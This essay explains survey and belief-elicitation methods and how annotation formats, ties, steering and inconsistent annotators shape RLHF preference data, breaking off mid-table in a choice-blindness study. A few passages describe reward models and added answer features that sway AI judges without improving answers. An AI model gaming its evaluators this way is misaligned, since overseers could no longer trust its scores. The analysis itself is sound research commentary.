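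### Paying for honest answers

People who answer surveys gain nothing by thinking hard, so economists often pay them for accuracy. Honest reports have to earn the most on average, and under one obvious scheme they don't. The scheme counts the outcome as 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then pays 1 minus the distance between the outcome and the reported probability. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.8 will earn 0.68 on average if she reports 0.8, but 0.8 if she reports 1, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

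The quadratic score squares the distance, which penalizes large errors much more than small ones:

score = 1 − (outcome − report)²

Suppose her credence is p and she reports r. With probability p the event happens and she loses (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − p it doesn't and she loses r². On average, she expects

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

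Only the last term depends on her report. It subtracts a square, so it can only reduce her expected score, and it is zero when r = p. She therefore does best by reporting exactly what she believes. But a small lie barely lowers her expected score. Reporting 0.7 when she believes 0.8 lowers it by 0.1², or one cent when a perfect score pays a dollar.

The proof assumes that she is risk-neutral, which means that she cares only about her average payment. Many people would give up a little on average to avoid a bad result. Suppose the satisfaction she gets from money grows with its square root, so that each extra cent matters less than the one before. Her credence is still 0.8:

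| Report | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.840 | 0.904 |
| 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.836 | 0.907 |

Her best report is about 0.74, the value of r that maximizes 0.8√(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2√(1 − r²). Reporting 0.74 instead of 0.8 earns her slightly less on average, but she loses less if she is wrong. The researcher will record her credence as 0.74 even though it is still 0.8.

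In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed a remedy in which the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of the payment. Suppose a respondent believes an event has a probability of 0.8. If she reports 0.8, she has a 96% chance of the prize when the event happens and a 36% chance when it doesn't. Because she can only win or not win, she can't play safe by aiming for a middling payment. Whatever her attitude to risk, she wants the highest overall chance of the prize, and she gets it by reporting 0.8.

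This works in theory, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), found that it fails in practice. They gave participants the true odds and asked them to report a probability, so any departure from those odds was a false report. Telling people exactly how the rule worked made false reports more common, and people were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. Their working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reports an error rate above 40% when people had full information about the incentives, with only 15% of participants consistently truthful. False reports tended towards the middle of the scale.

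Suppose someone who thinks an event is 80% likely reports 0.7 instead of 0.8. Her chance of the prize rises from 36% to 51% if the event doesn't happen, and falls only from 96% to 91% if it does. The 15-point gain can look worth the 5-point loss if she forgets that she considers the event four times as likely to happen as not. Weighted by those odds, the gain is worth 3 points and the loss 4. Danz and colleagues similarly attribute the false reports to a misunderstanding of the incentives, and their attempts to correct it helped only somewhat.

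*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, so it is a check on the calculations and not a second experiment. The finding also gives economists who use the rule reason to question it, because if people are most honest when they don't know what they are being paid for, the design of the payment can't be what makes them honest.

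### Answers pulled to the middle

People's answers can drift towards the middle even when nobody pays them. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, suggest that this happens because people doubt their own reasoning. In experiments with more than 3,000 people, they asked participants for an answer and then how likely it was that the best possible answer lay close to it. They call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty. This differs from uncertainty about the world, because you can be sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads without knowing how it will land.

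In one task, a computer picks bag A or bag B and draws a ball from it. Suppose bag A has a 10% chance of being picked and holds 75 red balls and 25 blue ones, while bag B holds 25 red and 75 blue. The ball is red. The probability that it came from bag A is

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 0.25

Few people can work this out in their heads. In Enke and Graeber's model, they arrive at a rough estimate and combine it with a default, the answer they would give without thinking:

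answer = λ × estimate + (1 − λ) × default

The stated probability is a weighted average of a person's own estimate and a default, and the weight on the estimate, λ, is smaller when the person's reasoning is less precise. If the default is 50% and λ is 0.6, someone whose estimate is 25% will answer 35%, and someone whose estimate is 90% will answer 74%. The same person will therefore look too worried about unlikely events and too relaxed about likely ones, although she has no general tendency to be either.

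The results fit the model. People gave answers closer to 50% when they were more uncertain. When the researchers made problems harder, for instance by writing the numbers as algebraic expressions, people became less certain and their answers moved further towards 50%.

Enke and Graeber used the binarized scoring rule to pay for answers about the bags, and that rule might have caused some of this pull toward 50%. But they also asked people, without paying for answers, for the chance that $100 invested in American shares would be worth less than a given amount a year later. The uncertain people's forecasts were again closer to 50%.

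A middling answer is hard to interpret. A report of 60% might come from someone who has thought carefully and believes 60%, or from someone whose reasoning points to 90% but who barely trusts it. Enke and Graeber's follow-up question is easy to ask and helps to separate the two. It can't show what the second person would have believed if they had thought more clearly, or whether they would have reached a belief at all.

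### When the bet alters the belief

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered measuring a person's beliefs by the odds at which they would bet. He saw that some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, which would distort the measurement. He also worried that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter his state of opinion". He compared this to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which changes the field.

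Economists have found that asking people to predict what others will do in a game can change how they play it. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, and the experimenter increases the total and shares it equally. Rachel Croson found in 2000 that people paid in less when they also had to predict what the others would do. Simon Gächter and Elke Renner found in 2010 that paying for accurate predictions raised contributions. Elisabet Rutström and Nathaniel Wilcox reported in 2009 that paying for predictions under a scoring rule changed how people played the early rounds of a repeated two-person game, but only for the player whose possible winnings were very unequal. Asking for predictions without paying for them did not have this effect.

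So stating a belief can change how people play later, though not in any consistent direction. These experiments also can't show that the belief itself changed. A player who has to predict her opponent's move may start thinking about the opponent for the first time, and then act differently on beliefs she already had.

*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked people to predict things such as the score of an upcoming football game. Some then divided 100% among all the possible ranges of points, for example 23% for 13 to 18 points and 48% for 19 to 24. Afterwards everyone rated their confidence in their original prediction in the same way. Over ten studies, dividing up the percentages usually made people more confident and never reliably less. The researchers had expected that thinking about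 every possible result would make people less confident. Hu and Simmons conclude that dividing up the percentages reinforces what people already believe.

Ramsey feared this kind of change. If someone is 60% sure of her prediction before the exercise and 65% sure after it, she honestly reports 65%. That is what she now believes, but the researcher set out to measure her earlier belief.

### Better ways to ask

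Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. A scale with marked options removes the excess of 50s, and researchers can also ask people what their answers mean. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. Analysts can then report the people without a view separately instead of guessing which 50s to discard.

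Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities that are equally specific. A doctor who asks herself how likely appendicitis is should also list the other diseases that could cause the pain, since "something else" will tend to get too little weight. Listing everything has a drawback too, because people's answers are pulled towards equal shares. An analyst can measure that pull by asking about the same event with two different sets of categories. The voter who said 57% with two options and 47% with six moved by 10 points when the equal share changed by 33.3, so the equal share has a weight of 0.3. The analyst can then recover her belief of 60% by calculating (57 − 0.3 × 50)/0.7. This relies on the model being right and on the weight staying the same, which may not be true of real people.

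Letting people choose their own level of confidence helps when they give ranges. The blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a procedure in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then said how sure they were that the truth lay between the limits. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident by about 12 points, but this was a large improvement on earlier studies.

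Frequencies may be easier to think about than percentages. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* describes a survey in which some people gave the percentage chance of an avalanche and others said how many they would expect on 100 slopes, or in 100 days. It cites earlier research suggesting that frequencies record people's beliefs more accurately. However, the survey's scale accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so nobody could report a risk between zero and 1 in 100. That may be precise enough for avalanches, but anyone asking about extinction needs a scale that allows smaller probabilities, and would be wise to use it both with and without examples.

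The format that Hu and Simmons tested, in which people spread 100% over all the possible ranges, is the hardest to judge. In his dissertation, Uriel Haran found that the intervals implied by these answers contained the truth significantly more often than the 90% intervals people gave directly. This is an advantage if the aim is a forecast that allows for surprises. But Hu and Simmons point out that people may put a few percent on every range just because it is listed, even when they think the result is impossible. This would widen their intervals and improve their accuracy without reflecting any doubt.

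One of their studies compared such answers with what people were willing to bet. Football fans could take 20 cents for certain or risk it to win 40 cents if their prediction was close. The width of the interval was almost uncorrelated with that choice, whether people stated the interval directly (−0.05) or the researchers calculated it from the boxes (−0.11). Plainer questions about how confident the fans were and how likely they were to be right predicted the choice better, with correlations of 0.28.

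## Does the annotation format shape the preferences used to train AI?

Annotators who judge chatbot answers usually either score each answer on a scale or pick the better of two. Both tasks are supposed to show which answers people prefer, just as pricing bets and choosing between them were both supposed to show which bets people preferred. To test whether the task affects the preferences people express, researchers keep the answers the same and change the task.

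### Scores and comparisons

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared two ways of judging 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. Thirteen people scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the pairs side by side and either chose the better answer or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each item, then turned the scores into comparisons, so that an answer scoring 5 counted as preferred to one scoring 4.

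| | Compared: equal | Compared: first better | Compared: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scored: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scored: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two tasks agreed on 40.6% of the pairs and disagreed on 59.4%. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the AI model GPT-3.5, but its tables swap these figures.) In 45% of the pairs, one task recorded a tie and the other a winner. Only 14.2% were true reversals, in which one answer got the higher score but the other won the comparison.

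A tie in one task and a winner in the other need not be a contradiction. An annotator who finds one answer slightly better may honestly give both a 6 and still pick the better one when she sees them together. About 80% of the scores were 5, 6 or 7, which left little room to record small differences. Both tasks produced a winner in 41.5% of the pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those, compared with the half expected by chance.

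Even that third can't all be attributed to the format, because different people did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one annotator agreed with the majority of three others who made the same comparisons, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 40.6 + 45/2, or 63.1%, so the scores matched the comparisons about as well as one annotator matched others doing the same task. The format may well have contributed, since the table compares the combined judgments of two groups of three, which should agree more often than one person agrees with a group, but the 59% figure doesn't measure how much of the disagreement the format caused.

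### What each task makes people notice

The paper's abstract gives an example in which annotators supposedly scored denser answers higher but cared more about accuracy when comparing answers. The example in the appendix shows almost the reverse. The instructions asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither answer left a blank. One was short, and the other was a rambling story about an orange, a knife and a sip of juice. Two of the three people who compared them chose the story, and one explained that it made a riddle of the task while the short answer was boring. But the three people who scored the story listed the instructions it broke and gave it 2, 1 and 2. The short answer got 4, 4 and 5.

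People who score a single answer have little except the instructions to judge it by. When both answers in a comparison break the instructions, people may choose between them on another basis, such as which is more fun to read. Scale compatibility, which helps to explain why prices favour long shots, explains little here because nothing in the answers comes in units from 1 to 7. One example with three people per format can't establish a general preference for dense answers in either format. Across the whole data set, Bansal and colleagues found no sign that length affected the scores or the comparisons.

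They also had people score both answers side by side, from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the scores given separately in 58% of pairs, about as often as the comparisons had. This hints that seeing the answers together matters more than whether people score them or choose between them, though ordinary disagreement between people inflates this figure too.

### A model can look better in its own format

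Human judgments were too few to train on, so Bansal and colleagues collected about 71,000 from GPT-3.5. They trained one reward model on its scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new questions, and each reward model picked its favourite. Finally, people judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. The table gives the gain in win rate over an Alpaca answer taken at random:

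| How people judged | Picks of the model trained on scores | Picks of the model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Scores | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

A developer who tested with comparisons would conclude that comparisons make much better training data, while one who tested with scores would see no real difference, since 0.7 points is too little to mean anything with 553 questions. With human judges, only the system trained on comparisons clearly looked better in its own format. When GPT-3.5 did the judging and the researchers used a different kind of reward model, each system did better in its own format. The system trained on scores did better on scores (47.7% against 42.0%) and worse on comparisons (43.9% against 47.3%).

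A reward model trained on comparisons will learn to favor whatever sways judges when they compare answers, perhaps including liveliness, and will select answers with more of it. The same quality then sways judges who compare the selected answers. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the scores into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same formula, so it comes from the judgments rather than the formula.

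### Newer judges

Alpaca is long obsolete, and AI models now supply many of the judgments, so later studies mostly compare formats using AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested what happens when a model adds features to a weaker answer that the judge favors but that don't improve the answer. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared answers and in 9% when it scored them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave competing answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners when they compared the answers, and often picked a different one when asked again. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that every model it tested was inconsistent between scoring and comparing, especially on hard questions.

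These results favour scores if the aim is a judge that is hard to fool. But a judge that gives nearly every answer an 8 would also be very hard to fool, and it would be little help in choosing between two good answers.

They don't show how often people would reverse themselves on today's answers. Better models might make the problem worse. In Bansal's data, the two answers were 1.58 points apart on average when both tasks produced the same winner, and 1.28 points apart when the winners differed. If conflicts arise mainly between answers of similar quality, they should be more common when annotators compare two excellent answers.

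### When neither answer is better

A forced choice doesn't let annotators answer "equal" or "don't know", though they often call a tie when they can. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked people which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, and they answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings. Two AI judges with the same criteria called ties in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs.

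Instructions can discourage ties without removing the option. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators compared human and AI tutors on four qualities and could answer "Both are Equal", but only "when absolutely necessary". The first five annotators in the published results chose it in 5 of 600 judgments. The study had no comparison group without the warning, so we can't say how many ties it suppressed. In Bansal's study, the tie button was labeled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", but ties still made up 31% of the results.

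What happens to ties can change what a reward model learns. Suppose 30 annotators in 100 prefer answer A, 10 prefer answer B, and 60 see no difference. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the final shares into a gap between the two scores:

| What happens to the 60 | Share choosing A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discards them | 75% | +1.10 |
| They have to choose, and split evenly | 60% | +0.41 |
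| They have to choose, and all take B because it is longer | 30% | −0.85 |

Bansal and colleagues discarded ties because the standard formula can't use them. Discarding ties still ranks the right answer first, but it makes a mild preference look strong. In the last row, an extreme case, B comes out ahead although three times as many people prefer A as prefer B. That result comes from a habit people use to get past the question, so it is a manufactured view.

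### Five layouts for the same tweets

Before chatbots, most annotation meant labeling text, and the evidence on format is cleaner there. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five screen layouts and asked them whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Each of the 3,000 tweets got three judgments in every layout, and everyone read the same definitions.

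| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators labeled a quarter more tweets as hate speech in the layout with the most such labels than in the layout with the fewest. They were randomly assigned to layouts, so differences between people are an unlikely explanation. Both labels, "offensive" and "hate speech", were least common when they appeared on a single screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators who tick "offensive" there may feel they are done and not consider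 hate speech, whereas a separate screen makes them answer that question. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, each label was more common if it came in the first round, perhaps because they were tired by the second.

The researchers then trained BERT, a language model, on the labels from each layout. The models trained on the single-screen labels were the least accurate at detecting offensive language, even when tested on labels from that same layout. Unlike in Bansal's study, models had no advantage when tested on labels from the layout they were trained on. This may be because the layouts changed how readily people ticked a box more than what they counted as offensive.

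Kern and colleagues don't say which percentage is right. The differences between layouts are errors if each tweet has one true label, but if all five layouts are equally valid, whoever designs the screen partly decides what "hate speech" means.

The order of the questions also matters, though how much is uncertain. In a 2022 study by Beck and colleagues, which Kern's team describes, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. In the 2023 experiment, the figures were 29.6% and 28.2%. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), also by Beck's team, found that the order of the tweets changed people's judgments too. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective than it otherwise would have.

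Developers can fairly easily correct for the effect of item order by shuffling the items separately for each annotator. The order then sways annotators in different directions, and the effect mostly averages out. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of a layout that all annotators share.

Adding steps to the annotation process can also shift the answers. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an elicitation step meant to bring annotators' lived experience into their work. The 60 people who went through it gave an average harm rating of 3.12, while the 44 who did not averaged 2.78. The difference was larger among people without relevant experience (0.40 points) than among people with it (0.28), the opposite of the expected pattern if the step worked by helping people draw on that experience. The step may instead have suggested to annotators that there was harm to find.

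### Teaching people how to prefer

Designers can also change the format to make people's answers fit what the algorithm assumes about them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. A car loses 1 point for every move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules, watched pairs of short clips and said which clip in each pair they preferred.

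Suppose two clips each start five moves from the goal and last three moves. In the coin clip, the car wanders off, picks up a coin and ends six moves from the goal. In the direct clip, it drives straight towards the goal and ends two moves away.

Partial return is the number of points earned during the clip. The coin clip earns −3 + 1, or −2, and the direct clip earns −3, so the coin clip is better.

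Regret is the number of points lost by not driving as well as possible. From the start, the best possible total is −5 + 50, or 45. After the coin clip, the best possible total is −2 − 6 + 50, or 42, so the coin clip's regret is 3. After the direct clip, it is −3 − 2 + 50, or 45, so the direct clip's regret is 0, which makes it the better clip.

Most RLHF algorithms assume that people judge by partial return. If someone judges by regret instead and picks the direct clip, such an algorithm will wrongly infer that she dislikes coins, because both clips have three moves and differ only in the coin. Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that regret describes people's choices better. But partial return is simpler to compute with, and no formula will fit everyone, so instead of changing the algorithm's assumption, the researchers tried to get people to judge the way the algorithm assumes they do.

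They did this in three ways. First, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. Second, they taught people to calculate one of the two and base their preferences on it. Third, they changed only the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" to encourage partial return, or which path "reflects better decision-making" to encourage regret.

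| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teaching the calculation | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teaching it, then judging a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

The researchers think learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game wore people out. People's untrained choices were also fairly close to regret already, which left less room for a shift. In another version of the driving game, where tunnels sent the car to random places, neither reworded question significantly shifted people's choices in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted choices towards a model it was not meant to encourage.

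Steering people this way may measure their preferences better, or it may only get them to answer as instructed. The case for better measurement is that "Which path do you prefer?" is vague. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, though buying the ticket was a bad decision. Someone can believe both, so it helps to specify which one the question is about. The researchers also knew the true points, which gave them an independent check. They had the algorithm infer the points from each group's choices, then tested how well a car would drive if it pursued those inferred points. Steering people usually led to better driving.

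People who had learned to calculate partial return were an exception. Their choices fitted the partial-return model much better, but the points inferred from those choices led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to a technical limit on what such choices can reveal about the points. Whatever the cause, people's answers can match an algorithm's assumptions more closely without revealing more about what they value.

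The researchers say their method aims to change only how a person uses her reward function to answer, not the reward function itself. This is plausible in the driving game, because the experimenters supplied the reward function and participants had no prior view of what a coin was worth. An annotator who judges two replies to a grieving user is given no reward function, and may work out what matters while reading the question. Asking her which reply "has better immediate outcomes" could then change what she values in a reply, not just how she reports it. The experiments can't rule this out, because they fixed the reward function in advance.

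### Answering for yourself or for a machine

Annotators also know what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game to test whether this matters. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers between $1 and $6, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from other people. Some participants learned beforehand that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this throughout.

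The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less. In a second experiment, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, so self-interest can't be the whole reason. But turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents, because participants received only 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round.

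Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same pattern across five experiments. They also invited people back to play again and told them that this time their responses would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI earlier still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Acting on a strict standard of fairness may also have made people believe in it more, much as the Swedish participants who argued for altered answers moved towards those answers.

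Treiman and colleagues see a problem for any AI meant to learn people's preferences, because people act differently when they train it. But their training answers aren't necessarily false. A man might accept $2 because it is better than nothing, and still think that a machine shouldn't make such offers. Both views can be sincere, because they answer different questions. The difference is a problem for a company that wants to predict which offers people will accept, but the training answers may be more relevant to a company that wants to know how its AI should treat people.

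Paid annotators nearly always know they are training an AI, so ordinary annotation work has no comparison group of people who don't know. Some annotators may choose the reply they think a chatbot ought to give over the one they would rather receive, but an experiment on a bargaining game can't measure how many do.

### What annotators are for

Whether it is acceptable to steer annotators depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. If annotators act as an extension of the system's designers, training them to apply the designers' standards is quality control. If they provide evidence of what people think, training can legitimately clarify the question but does harm when it suggests the answer. If they have authority over how the system should behave, telling them what to prefer defeats the purpose of consulting them. Coyne recommends splitting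 annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the most suitable role for each. For example, a company could reasonably tell annotators what counts as a factual error but let them decide whether a joke is in poor taste.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF, which developers often describe as learning human values, is partly a survey and partly content moderation. Like a survey, it collects and combines people's judgments, but as in moderation, companies tell raters in advance what "good" behaviour means, then filter out or merge their disagreements. They find that current practice falls short of established survey standards, including on whether the questions measure what they are supposed to and which population the raters represent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint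 based on individual annotators' inconsistent answers.

Survey researchers typically check for format effects by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the questionnaire, as Kern's team did with its five layouts. They also publish the wording so that others can judge what the answers mean. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little for outsiders to do this. According to Lambert's textbook, as of 2026 not even an open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

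## Are annotators' answers stable, and what do unstable answers do to a model?

The simplest way to check whether an annotator's answers are stable is to ask the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that most preference datasets don't allow this, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one generated with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of the pairs. They were more consistent where they had first called an answer "much better" (73.9%) than where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%),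 though with so few pairs that difference could be chance.

By the same arithmetic as for survey answers, people who give their usual answer 80% of the time will repeat themselves 68% of the time. On this reading, about one label in five departs from what the annotator would usually say. (The true share may be a little lower, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.)

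### "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which covers 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models. People rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. One person who wrote "Hello" and received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" rated that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

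There were 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply, from the same model and to the same message, scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | 25 | The greeting |
| Constructed preference | Whichever consideration came to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
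| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A real but wavering view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

The types call for different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, redesign questions that lead people to construct preferences, and repair tasks that confuse people. They would give full weight in training only to genuine preferences, whether settled or not.

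The counts are less informative than the categories. The researchers classified each case by reading the exchange and judging, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They thought nobody could have a preference about greetings and thank-yous, so they counted all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. They cite the close match between content and type as evidence for the taxonomy, but they had used the content to assign the type. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. Because they looked only at ratings that differed, 25 out of 44 doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among annotators' answers in general.

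PRISM's design suggests a more mundane explanation for some of these cases. After the opening message, each screen showed two replies from the same model to the same message, and a model sometimes writes the same thing twice. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a thank-you that mentions tips on investing, rated 100 and 50. Two copies on one screen seem likelier than two conversations that happened to produce the same words. Someone who sees identical replies side by side might move the sliders apart because the task seems to want a winner, which tells us little about how stable her views are over time. (The three ratings of "Hello" must come from at least two screens, since no screen showed three replies from one model.)

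Such duplicates also do little damage in training. A reward model gives identical texts identical scores, so the difference in scores is zero whichever copy the annotator chose.

The paper's broader figures have a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated replies to very similar prompts, and in 136 of them the scores were at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same reply. In the others, people had given different scores to different replies, which is what the slider is for. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure probably includes many pairs with different replies too, because it is close to the 55% for 43,933 pairs that the researchers matched by prompt.

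### Two wordings of one request

The second dataset came from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons between equivalent requests, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart.

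| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat large differences between a person's two ratings as framing effects, but only the reactor pair clearly looks like one, because its wording shifted the average by 15 points. In the app pair, the differences almost cancelled out across people, as they would if the ratings contained random error. To find out how much the wording contributed, we would need to know how much people's ratings differ when they see the same wording twice.

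The requests may not be equivalent either. One reactor request mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximizing power output, so a reader could take the first for sabotage and the second for a reckless attempt to generate more electricity. Only one of the app requests specifies that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses. Neither difference justifies a score of 0 for a dangerous reactor plan, but they could explain some of the less extreme disagreements.

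Evidence from the four pairs that the researchers did not consider equivalent is harder to dismiss. In 7.9% of those comparisons, people rated the worse request more than 15 points lower than the other. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Those two ratings might reflect a slip, inattention or confusion about the scale, but they are unlikely to reflect a considered view.

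### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of the majority verdicts on whether a request is harmful. They also found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. If this is right, inconsistent annotators make the data more permissive as well as noisier.

This depends on how the researchers measured consistency. They divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues had written requests to range from benign to harmful, so requests on the same theme often deserve different scores. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about how schools protect pupils' records and 95 to a request for help stealing them will therefore look less consistent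 than one who gives everything about privacy an 80 without reading it.

The scale's upper limit may also contribute to the link with strictness. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five requests 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, a variance of 450. A stricter annotator finds each request 30 points worse but can't go above 100, so she answers 60, 75, 90, 100 and 100. Her variance is 240, although she is no more careful. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for some of this, but not all if the limit affects harmful themes more than others.

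The 18.6% figure is doubtful. It comes from a simulation with panels of five annotators, in which a request counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from the whole group, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% is almost exactly the two counts added together, 28 out of 150, even though only the first count involves removing inconsistent annotators.

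Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, so some verdicts would change no matter which annotators a developer removed. If 55% of people consider a request harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will agree 59% of the time, and two such panels will reach different verdicts almost half the time. The effect of removing a chosen half of the annotators should therefore be compared with the effect of removing half at random. Removing the more lenient half will make verdicts stricter even if those annotators hold their views as firmly as the rest.

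### Explaining a choice you didn't make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice blindness experiments, in which people defended photographs or political answers they had not chosen. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. After half of their choices, they were shown the answer they had picked on a new page and asked to explain why. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, labeled as the one they had selected as better.

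People reported only 18 of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the person praised that answer as specific and accurate.

But what people wrote suggests that many of them remembered their choice. Wu used AI models to sort the explanations and checked the results by hand:

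| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
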